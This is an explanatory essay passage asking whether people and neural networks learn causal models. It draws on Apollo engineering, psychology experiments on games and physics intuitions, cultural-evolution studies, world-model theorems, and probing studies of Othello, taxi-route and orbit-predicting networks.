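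They could do this partly because they had designed the parts to affect one another as little as possible. Only about 100 wires joined the rocket to the spacecraft, and 36 joined the lander to the rest of the spacecraft. Low wrote that one person could fully understand the connection between rocket and spacecraft, and that ten times as many wires might have needed a hundred times as many people. This design brought the engineers' problem closer to the easy case of the launch search, in which the learner can correct each setting separately. They needed a causal model to know which parts could affect which others before they could trust a test of one part alone. The igniter pipe on Apollo 6 failed because that knowledge was incomplete.

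## How people cope with unfamiliar problems

The Apollo engineers had theories, test results and a large organisation, so their success does not show how well a person copes alone with something new. Experimenters can study this by giving people an unfamiliar problem and controlling what they know about it.

### Building a theory of a new game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people each play six of 90 simple video games, with 20 people playing each game. The researchers told them which keyboard keys they could use and asked them to try to work out how each game worked. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied from player to player, so nothing looked like a key or an enemy. People typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

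To see whether building a causal theory could account for this speed, the researchers wrote a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). Its theory of a game covers how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

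P(theory | observations) ∝ P(observations | theory) × P(theory)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". All theories start out equally probable. Suppose the player's block touches a red block and the red block vanishes. That event is almost impossible under any theory in which the player pushes red blocks, so EMPA can drop all such theories, whatever their rules for blue or green blocks. One collision can therefore rule out an enormous number of theories.

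EMPA also plans collisions between kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch each other, even if bringing them together takes many moves. It uses its most probable theory as a simulator to plan these moves, and later to find a way to win.

The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying two fractions:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps has an efficiency score of 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times less. EMPA was between one-tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a later version of the system in the Frostbite comparison, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

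The games also reproduced Chollet's example of learning to avoid cars. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times before learning to avoid them, whereas Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

EMPA had some large advantages. The games were written in the same description language as its theories, so the right theory was almost certainly among those it could consider. It also received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether it would work in an environment that fitted its possible theories less well, and they did not rule out that a system with less built-in knowledge could do the same. Their results show that building and testing causal theories is enough to learn these games at human speed. The results also make it plausible that people do something similar, since people and EMPA both took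 short, direct paths to particular objects, but a program can match human behaviour without working the same way.

### Children and gears

Children can find causes by experiment before they have been to school. In 2007 the psychologists Laura Schulz and Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Clark Glymour published a study of preschool children and a toy with a switch and two gears. When both gears were in place and the switch was on, both gears turned. Four different mechanisms could produce this, and taking off one gear at a time tells them apart:

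| Gear A with B taken off | Gear B with A taken off | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Stays still | The switch turns A, and A turns B |
| Stays still | Turns | The switch turns B, and B turns A |
| Turns | Turns | The switch turns each gear separately |
| Stays still | Stays still | Each gear needs the other |

The children could work out the mechanism from results like these. They could also use knowledge of the mechanism to predict what would happen when someone took off a gear. In a further experiment, children played freely with the toy, and their play produced evidence from which the mechanism could be learned.

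Someone who only watched the complete toy would never find the answer, just as the barometer's owner could not tell from her records whether the needle causes the rain. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people usually avoid this difficulty by acting on the world and seeing what follows. The children use a kind of trial and error, but they need only two well-chosen trials to settle the question. This is a problem for premise 2 only if the premise requires people to have the causal model before they try anything.

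### What people already know

The Frostbite comparison suggested that people learn games quickly because of their prior knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much different kinds of knowledge contribute. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. Then they changed how the game looked without changing its layout, goal or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

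| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
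| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the clues hidden, players moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many who finished said they had done so only by memorising the game. The researchers made another version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the control keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

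To check whether the disguised games were harder for any player, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game, since the full one was too difficult for it. Hiding the objects' identities made no significant difference to the program, but it took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, perhaps because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns the same way.

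Familiar pictures account for only part of the human advantage. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The program needed about 4 million in both cases, roughly 600 times as many as people needed with the textures. Very general expectations seem to matter more than familiar pictures, such as that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things that look the same will behave the same. Those expectations still worked in the games of Tsividis and colleagues, where the blocks had no meaningful shapes but each kind had its own colour, which helps to explain why people learned those games in minutes.

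Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In one game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

These results support Chollet's view that people handle new situations by recombining familiar elements. They also show that people do badly when they can't recognise those elements, because they fall back on the slow trial and error that premise 3 attributes to machines. An astronaut on the Moon is much better off than a player of the fully disguised game, because rocks there still look like rocks and things still fall.

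### False beliefs about motion

People's causal models are often wrong, even about things they see every day. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball that has just rolled out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight because the tube is no longer bending its path. Over half of the students had serious misconceptions, including many who had studied physics. Many thought an object could keep curving with no force acting on it.

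Andrea diSessa described a related mistake in 1982. He had students use turns and kicks to steer a "dynaturtle", an object on a computer screen that moves without friction. Students tended to kick it in the direction they wanted it to go and forget the motion it already had. If one kick sends the dynaturtle up the screen and it then gets an equally strong kick to the right, it moves diagonally.

*If the moon doesn't need gravity, why do we?* (Guzey, 2022), a satirical essay about claims that AI lacks understanding, quotes diSessa's explanation of why years of everyday experience had not taught the students this. Friction soon slows most moving things, so kicking them in the intended direction usually works. Where it doesn't, people change the situation so that it does, as a soccer player does by stopping the ball before kicking it again. The students had in effect learned from a training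 distribution full of friction, and their model failed outside it.

Guzey also quotes a 1985 study by Halloun and Hestenes, which found that 82% of college physics students believed at the start of their course that an object's own properties, such as its shape, affect how it falls in a vacuum. Demonstrations changed their opinions no more than discussion did. Most of the students who resisted at first changed their minds after long conversations, mainly because they noticed that their own ideas contradicted each other.

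The same kind of intuition caused trouble in orbit. In June 1965 James McDivitt, the commander of Gemini 4, tried to fly to the spent upper stage of his rocket by pointing at it and firing his thrusters. He could not reach it. A spacecraft that speeds up towards a target ahead of it rises into a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. For a circular orbit at radius r, with speed v and period T, a small increase in speed Δv lengthens the period by about

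ΔT = 3 × T × Δv / v

At a height of 185 km, a spacecraft travels at 7.79 km/s and takes about 5,290 seconds to complete an orbit. Speeding up by 10 m/s makes the next orbit about 20 seconds longer, so the spacecraft ends it roughly 160 km behind where it would have been if the crew had done nothing. In December 1965, Gemini 6A met Gemini 7 by following a calculated series of thruster firings, some of which looked wrong to people without training.

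Which causal model people were using therefore matters for premise 2. The model used to bring two spacecraft together was a set of written equations, which the crews had to learn to trust over their own sense of how things move.

People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets work. After writing step-by-step explanations, the participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings dropped much less for knowledge of facts, such as the names of capital cities, and of film plots. People know whether they can name a capital, but they can easily mistake being able to use a lock for knowing how it works inside.

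Lange and Kording consider such gaps in people's models reasonable, because the world is too complicated for anyone to model in full and a person needs a model only good enough to guide the next action. That works for a lock, which its owner can take apart if it jams, but it is less reassuring for a machine that has to work the first time.

### Whether cultures know more than people do

Few people could explain most of the technology around them, so much of the knowledge they need has to come from elsewhere. The United States had put twelve people on the Moon by 1972, but in a 2012 survey of 2,200 Americans, 26% answered that the Sun goes round the Earth.

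The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to accumulated culture. People copy what successful people do, including details whose purpose they don't know. Some copies differ by accident or through small experiments, and people copy the better versions more often. Over many generations this can produce methods that no individual could have invented and that none of their users can explain.

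One of Henrich's main examples is manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties can release cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, people scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. The damage from badly prepared manioc can take years to appear, so a cook who skipped a step would notice no harm and might sensibly conclude that the step was useless. She is safer copying the whole procedure than reasoning from what she can see.

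Henrich also describes European explorers who failed in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia. They had eaten large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but they probably didn't know how to remove a harmful enzyme when preparing it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Premise 2 might lead one to expect Burke and Wills to succeed, since they were capable adults in a novel situation with strong reasons to think hard. Their reasoning failed because they had no way to know about the enzyme.

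### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a device could improve in this way without its makers understanding it better. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. A wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are near the hub. It can also get a better start if the weights are placed unequally so that its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side.

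The participants were French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and could see the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have taken a little over 23 seconds.

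After their tries, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and had to pick the faster wheel in each pair or answer "no difference". Guessing would have given an average of 3.3 correct answers. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5, so scores did not improve even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory of the wheel, but this made little difference to how fast the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both the distance of the weights from the hub and the position of the centre of mass. Those who were told only about the distance from the hub mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to discover that an unbalanced one might start faster.

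Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, that being given a theory narrowed what people tried, whether or not the theory was accurate. They give the example of early jet engines, whose designers attached each turbine blade to its disc at a point close to the part of the blade that sits in the hot gas. Heat therefore spread into the disc, and engineers had to make it from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. According to Derex and colleagues, the flaw went unnoticed for many years.

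### The defence of technical reasoning

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon doubted the wheel result. They believe people improve technology through technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and apply what they learn in one situation to another. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team member explains that they suspected the test was flawed. "No difference" was never the right answer, but students who expected all three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time, which could have hidden a real gain in understanding.

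The Lyon team built their own wheel and wrote two 24-question tests without that option. In their chains, understanding rose along with speed. Understanding also rose in a second study, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, in which people received only partial or degraded information from those before them.

A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains and reported the results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). They used the ten pairs of wheels and also graded each person's written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved from the first to the fourth person in a chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the wheel pairs were not related to either theory grades or wheel speed.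 The researchers concluded that the original test had measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

That is a good reason to distrust the claim that understanding did not improve. But everyone in the Gothenburg chains passed on both settings and a theory, so later participants inherited both better wheels and better explanations. Better explanations may have led to faster wheels, or people may have worked out the explanation from the fast wheels. Högberg and colleagues doubt that the experiment can show much about how technology evolved, partly because participants adjusted the wheel through a computer and some did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in the room.

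Making reasoning impossible is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, with 900 people in chains of five. One group adjusted a simulated wheel. A second adjusted four sliders that followed the same hidden rules, with no mention of a wheel. For a third, each setting of the sliders had a payoff drawn at random from the wheel's payoffs, so a good setting gave no clue about where to find a better one.

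Payoffs increased along the chains even in the third group. This can happen without any understanding, as long as people remember what worked. If they try settings at random and keep the best one so far, the best of n tries will on average beat a fraction n/(n + 1) of all settings, which is 83% after five tries and 96% after 25.

Being able to reason about causes still helped. In the first experiment, people earned about 11 pence more, out of a maximum of 40, when the sliders followed real rules. Some of that gain was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels always roll. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with unequal weights, in which the best wheel was the slowest one that still rolled all the way. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came from the first three people in each chain. People who saw a wheel did no better than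 those who saw only sliders.

The early advantage resembles the one in the launch search, where the learner only had to assume that more speed means more distance. A rough causal model shows which direction to go in, but it is of little use near the best setting, where small changes interact.

In all the wheel experiments, people improve a device that someone else has already designed. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports on people who had to make baskets for the first time, and suggests that they managed because they could predict what their actions would cause. Inventing something may depend more on causal reasoning than improving it does, and the first Moon landing required both invention and improvement.

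### The Hadza bow

The Hadza of northern Tanzania offer a test outside the laboratory. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, boys start to imitate bow-making at about three, and bows supply most of the meat the Hadza eat. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Robert Boyd, compared the hunters' beliefs about bows with engineers' findings. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would go faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to pull or the string sat farther from the wood.

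The bow-makers understood some of these effects and not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men knew no more about the causes than younger ones, and no one stood out as an expert, so they had not learned the rest from a lifetime of making and using bows. Some of them may have known more from practice than they could explain when asked.

Supporters of Henrich's view can point to the gaps in the bow-makers' understanding, and supporters of technical reasoning can point to what the bow-makers did understand. Harris thinks the two accounts are compatible. Partial knowledge is enough to make a good bow because a bow gives feedback within seconds and makers have had thousands of years to copy the good ones.

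### Two readings of the Moon landing

Both sides of this dispute cite the Moon landing. Yudkowsky attributes it to a general ability of the individual brain, while the other side attributes it to accumulated experience.

Individual reasoning explains the steps for which nobody had a tradition to follow or a successful predecessor to copy. Houbolt calculated the savings from lunar orbit rendezvous before anyone had tried it, and Muller and Sjogren inferred the Moon's mass concentrations from tracking records.

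This reading doesn't account for when the Moon landing happened. People with much the same brains had been looking at the Moon for tens of thousands of years before it. Individuals who face a new problem without the right inherited knowledge can fail badly, as Burke and Wills did, and university students still misjudge the path of a ball leaving a tube.

Accumulated experience explains why the landing happened in the 20th century and why von Braun's earlier rockets mattered so much. It is also consistent with the fact that the engineers never fully understood some parts of Apollo. Their knowledge of the F-1's injector was a little like the Hadza's knowledge of bows, though the engineers had much more theory to guide them.

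But Henrich's process alone cannot account for the Moon landing. It works by keeping the better versions of something people do repeatedly, and there had been no earlier crewed landings to choose from. It is also usually slow, yet Apollo 11 landed only eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the general point that a copied technique may keep working as long as the situation stays the same. Once the materials or the task change, people will often need to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it. The people who built rockets for the Moon had to adapt nearly everything they inherited.

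Much of the disagreement comes from using "culture" for two kinds of inheritance. Someone who learns to prepare manioc may receive the steps without the reasons, while someone who studies Newton receives a causal theory, the evidence for it and a method for applying it to cases Newton never considered. The Apollo engineers inherited their most important causal model in the second way, and then had to reason with it themselves.

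Premise 2 is therefore largely right about the flight path, if "people" means trained people with access to a library. The experiments give much less support to the idea that an individual can usually form a correct model of something truly unfamiliar and succeed in a few attempts. Even in the simple games used by Tsividis and colleagues, players took several hundred actions.

Both readings also understate the role of organisation. No single person could have explained the whole of Apollo, just as Rozenblit and Keil's participants could not explain how a lock works. The program could succeed despite this because its designers had kept the connections between the parts simple, so a person could understand one part completely without knowing how the parts around it worked.

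## Whether networks trained on data acquire causal models

The Apollo engineers learned Newton's theory from books, but some neural networks receive only raw data. Premise 4 implies that these networks cannot learn a causal model from that data. They might instead learn shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answers on the training distribution without representing causes. A network that relies on shortcuts can still score almost perfectly on ordinary tests, so researchers have had to look for other evidence of whether a network has a causal model.

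### What a successful agent must know

Two theorems from Google DeepMind connect success with having a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that can change. Each change is an intervention, such as setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it or adding noise to it. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no new training. Its regret, δ, measures how far it falls short:

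δ = expected result of the best possible decisions − expected result of the agent's decisions

If the regret is zero for every such change, the agent's decisions determine the full causal model of everything that affects the result. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ.

To prove this, Richens and Everitt looked for the points at which the agent's decision switches. The barometer can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella, without seeing the sky or the barometer, and scores a point if its choice suits the weather. It knows that with probability p someone will push the needle to "low", and that otherwise someone will make it rain. If the chance of rain after pushing the needle is x, the total chance of rain is p × x + (1 − p), and the best choice switches when this total passes one half. If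 the agent stops carrying the umbrella once p rises above 0.758, then

x = 1 − 0.5/0.758 = 0.34

This is the correct value of P(rain | do(low reading)). An agent with the rival model, in which the needle causes the rain, would use 0.9 for x and carry the umbrella at every value of p. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart by their choices alone.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, moved from single decisions to goals with up to n steps. Their agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is now a failure rate. They showed how to calculate from its choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

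√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001.

The method offers the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, if an engine lights nine times in ten, the agent can aim for at most k ignitions in 100 attempts, or for more than k. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 upwards, so the value of k at which it switches shows how reliable the engine is. The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals end with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

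| | Single decisions (2024) | Goals with many steps (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must do well at | All interventions of the kinds described, on any relevant variable | Goals with up to n steps |
| Effect of its actions | None on the environment | They change the environment |
| What it can observe | Perhaps only part of the environment, but it knows what has changed | The whole state of the environment |
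| Other assumptions | Finitely many values; the variables include all common causes; a few finely balanced cases are excluded | Finitely many states, each reachable from every other; fixed probabilities |
| What its choices determine | The causal model | The probability of each next state after each action |

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the later theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

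The 2025 theorem guarantees a slightly weaker kind of model. Because the pressure and the needle change together, an agent could predict both from one moment to the next without knowing which causes the other to change. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

These results support Chollet's view that an agent needs a model to cope with many different situations. They apply to any agent that performs well enough, however it learned, so they do not support his doubts about training. They also do not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt warn that a system cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The theorems concern the information that an agent's choices contain, and the agent may never use that information to plan. Researchers have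 to examine a particular network to find out whether it uses a model.

### Boards inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-type network on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board, until it could produce legal next moves. The paper then trained a probe, a small second network, to predict the state of each square from the numbers inside the first network. The probe's predictions were highly accurate.

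A probe can find information that the main network never uses, so the researchers changed the internal numbers to match a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. According to Richens and Everitt, this worked even for boards outside the training distribution. Changing the numbers is an intervention in Pearl's sense, carried out on the network itself, and the result is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board.

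At first, only a fairly complicated probe could read the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a probe using only a weighted sum could do it if it was trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

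Othello is a small domain with fixed rules, and the networks were trained on an enormous number of games. The experiments show that a network can learn a model from examples and use it, but they don't show how often this happens in messier settings.

### A street map with a lost taxi

Choosing legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

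Vafa and colleagues then tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the networks learned to predict the next turn. Nearly all their turns were legal, and they usually found the shortest route. But the map reconstructed from their routes had flyovers and streets with impossible orientations, and performance broke down when the researchers forced detours. Two routes that end at the same corner allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them as allowing different ones. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real street map.

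In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the most accurate of these networks, which had learned from random walks through the city, and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They could also move the taxi on this map by editing its encoded position. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn after the edit reached a nearby destination in at least one trial.

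To test whether the network had learned the streets, the researchers inserted its representation of an intersection, gave it a move and checked which intersection's representation became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network also tracked the direction of its destination. Removing this "goal compass" left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

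The failures occurred because the network stopped representing the taxi's position correctly. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, and if the signal for the taxi's position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map.

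In that test, the network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. In another condition, the experimenters replaced three-quarters of its choices with the least likely legal turn until it had just enough moves left to reach its destination, and the rate was 25.6%. Strengthening the position signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

This network learned only from examples and still acquired a map that it used to choose actions, which contradicts premise 4 as a general claim. But its failures give some support to premise 3, because it used the map least reliably in situations its training had hardly covered. A spacecraft's computer with perfect equations would have a similar problem if it lost track of the spacecraft's position.

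Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network uses similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, so confusing two of them often causes no immediate error. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had found something similar in Othello networks. They fine-tuned the networks (trained them further on a small set of new examples) to draw the board. The networks' drawings often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board.

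The networks had nevertheless learned a lot about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to predict whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first been trained to predict moves.

### Orbits without forces

The main experiment in the same 2025 study comes closest to the Moon case. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned about this force.

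A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position of planets from 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, with up to ten planets in each system. On new solar systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

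The researchers then fine-tuned the network to give the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the network's answers for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. If the network had been using Newton's law, the program should have found

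F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Instead, five samples of the network's answers produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect at all. A much simpler method that had the true masses, positions and speeds led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks instead of one law. If they are right, the network was a good predictive model but a poor causal one, like Kelvin's tide predictor.

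In a smaller experiment, they gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions along a planet's path, and the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other values, without being told that the numbers were forces, and repeated the task for five such systems. Most of the results were poor. All three models had presumably read Newton's law many times in training, so the difficulty may have been recognising that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

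### Kepler or Newton

Fine-tuning a network to examine it also changes it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal numbers that gave the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, where 1 would be a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to recover.

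The formula they extracted contained Newton's 1/r² term and a leftover part that depended on distance and the star's mass. They attributed the network's failure after fine-tuning to narrow data. Every star in the dataset they examined had the same mass, so the network could lower its error while losing track of speed and distance. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than the larger test, in which Vafa and colleagues varied the stars' masses.

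The result is good evidence that a network can answer poorly after fine-tuning even if it had the information beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the network used the force to predict orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed why the difference between having information and using it matters, by training networks that make predictions in two different ways.

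A Keplerian network fits an ellipse to many past positions and continues along it. A Newtonian network needs only the last two positions. If the star is at the origin and Δt is a short time step, then approximately

next = 2 × now − before − μ × now/|now|³ × Δt²

where "before", "now" and "next" are positions and μ is the strength of the star's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. For example, take a circular orbit with radius 1, μ = 1 and Δt = 0.2. From the positions (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

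Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions a transformer could use. With 100 positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse from inside the network almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.998 out of 1, and the forces less well, at about 0.9. With two positions, the score for forces rose to about 0.999 and the score for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. A network can therefore contain fairly accurate information about forces even when its main method is to fit ellipses.

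The Keplerian networks also predicted better over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. So rewarding accurate predictions would not have been enough to favour Newton's method. But the two methods should give very different results when an engine fires, because the firing puts the spacecraft on a new ellipse. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old path with the new one, while a network that used only the last two positions would predict accurately again within a few steps. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they used only undisturbed orbits.

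They had to correct two other problems before either method worked well. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide, more than five times the distance to the Moon. The network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it learned only a blurred map of space. Without accurate distances, it could not have calculated accurate forces.

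Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until some predicted planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much better at recovering from their own errors.

But the limit of two positions is a fairly strong hint. Liu and colleagues describe it as a general assumption that the future depends on the immediate past, but they chose two because they knew the form of Newton's laws. Their result shows that a network can learn either model from the same kind of data, depending on how people design it, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest.

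### Familiar problems with something changed

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by altering a familiar problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. In October 2024, Apple researchers published GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Most of the language models they tested did worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered scores much further.

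*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the effect of the altered versions with more careful statistics. For five models, the effect disappeared with every prompt tried. An altered test can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation, such as having larger numbers in its questions. The re-evaluation weakens the original finding, but it covered only older models with downloadable weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the best models of 2026 would do.

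Changing the rules is a harder test. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models tasks such as adding in base 9, where 27 + 15 makes 43, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. The models often did better than chance but clearly worse than on the usual versions. This suggests that they had learned somewhat general procedures, mixed with habits that fit only the common case. The result does not sharply distinguish them from people, who also do badly when a game hides the patterns they rely on.

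In 2025 a group at Arizona State University tested reasoning outside the training range. They trained small language models from scratch to solve puzzles that involve transforming strings of letters, writing out their reasoning step by step. The models did well on puzzles like those in training but poorly on puzzles that were longer or needed new operations. Like the network in Chollet's launch example, these models had almost no prior knowledge, so their results are weak evidence about models trained on much of the internet.

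*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tested whether two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, could discover the physical laws of simulated worlds by experiment, and analysed 50 runs in which they failed. In 15 of these, the model failed mainly because it never considered the right kind of law. Opus 4.7 failed eight times because it only measured what its favoured hypothesis predicted, instead of designing experiments to distinguish that hypothesis from its rivals. GPT-5.5 failed once for this reason and eight times because its simulations could not handle objects that came very close together.

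These failures differ from the orbit network's because the models proposed laws, ran experiments and simulated the consequences. They were at least trying to build causal models, though they sometimes did it badly. Stronger models have since overtaken both of them. GPT-6 Astra did far better in the kitchen-robot experiment once it could read the simulator's rules, so a language model may be much better at using a causal model than at inferring one from recordings.

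### More data, a different target or built-in laws

Some researchers expect networks trained to predict data to acquire causal models if the data are rich enough. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that to predict the culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel, a system must have understood the story. Internò and colleagues similarly hold that a broad understanding of physics can emerge from large and diverse data.

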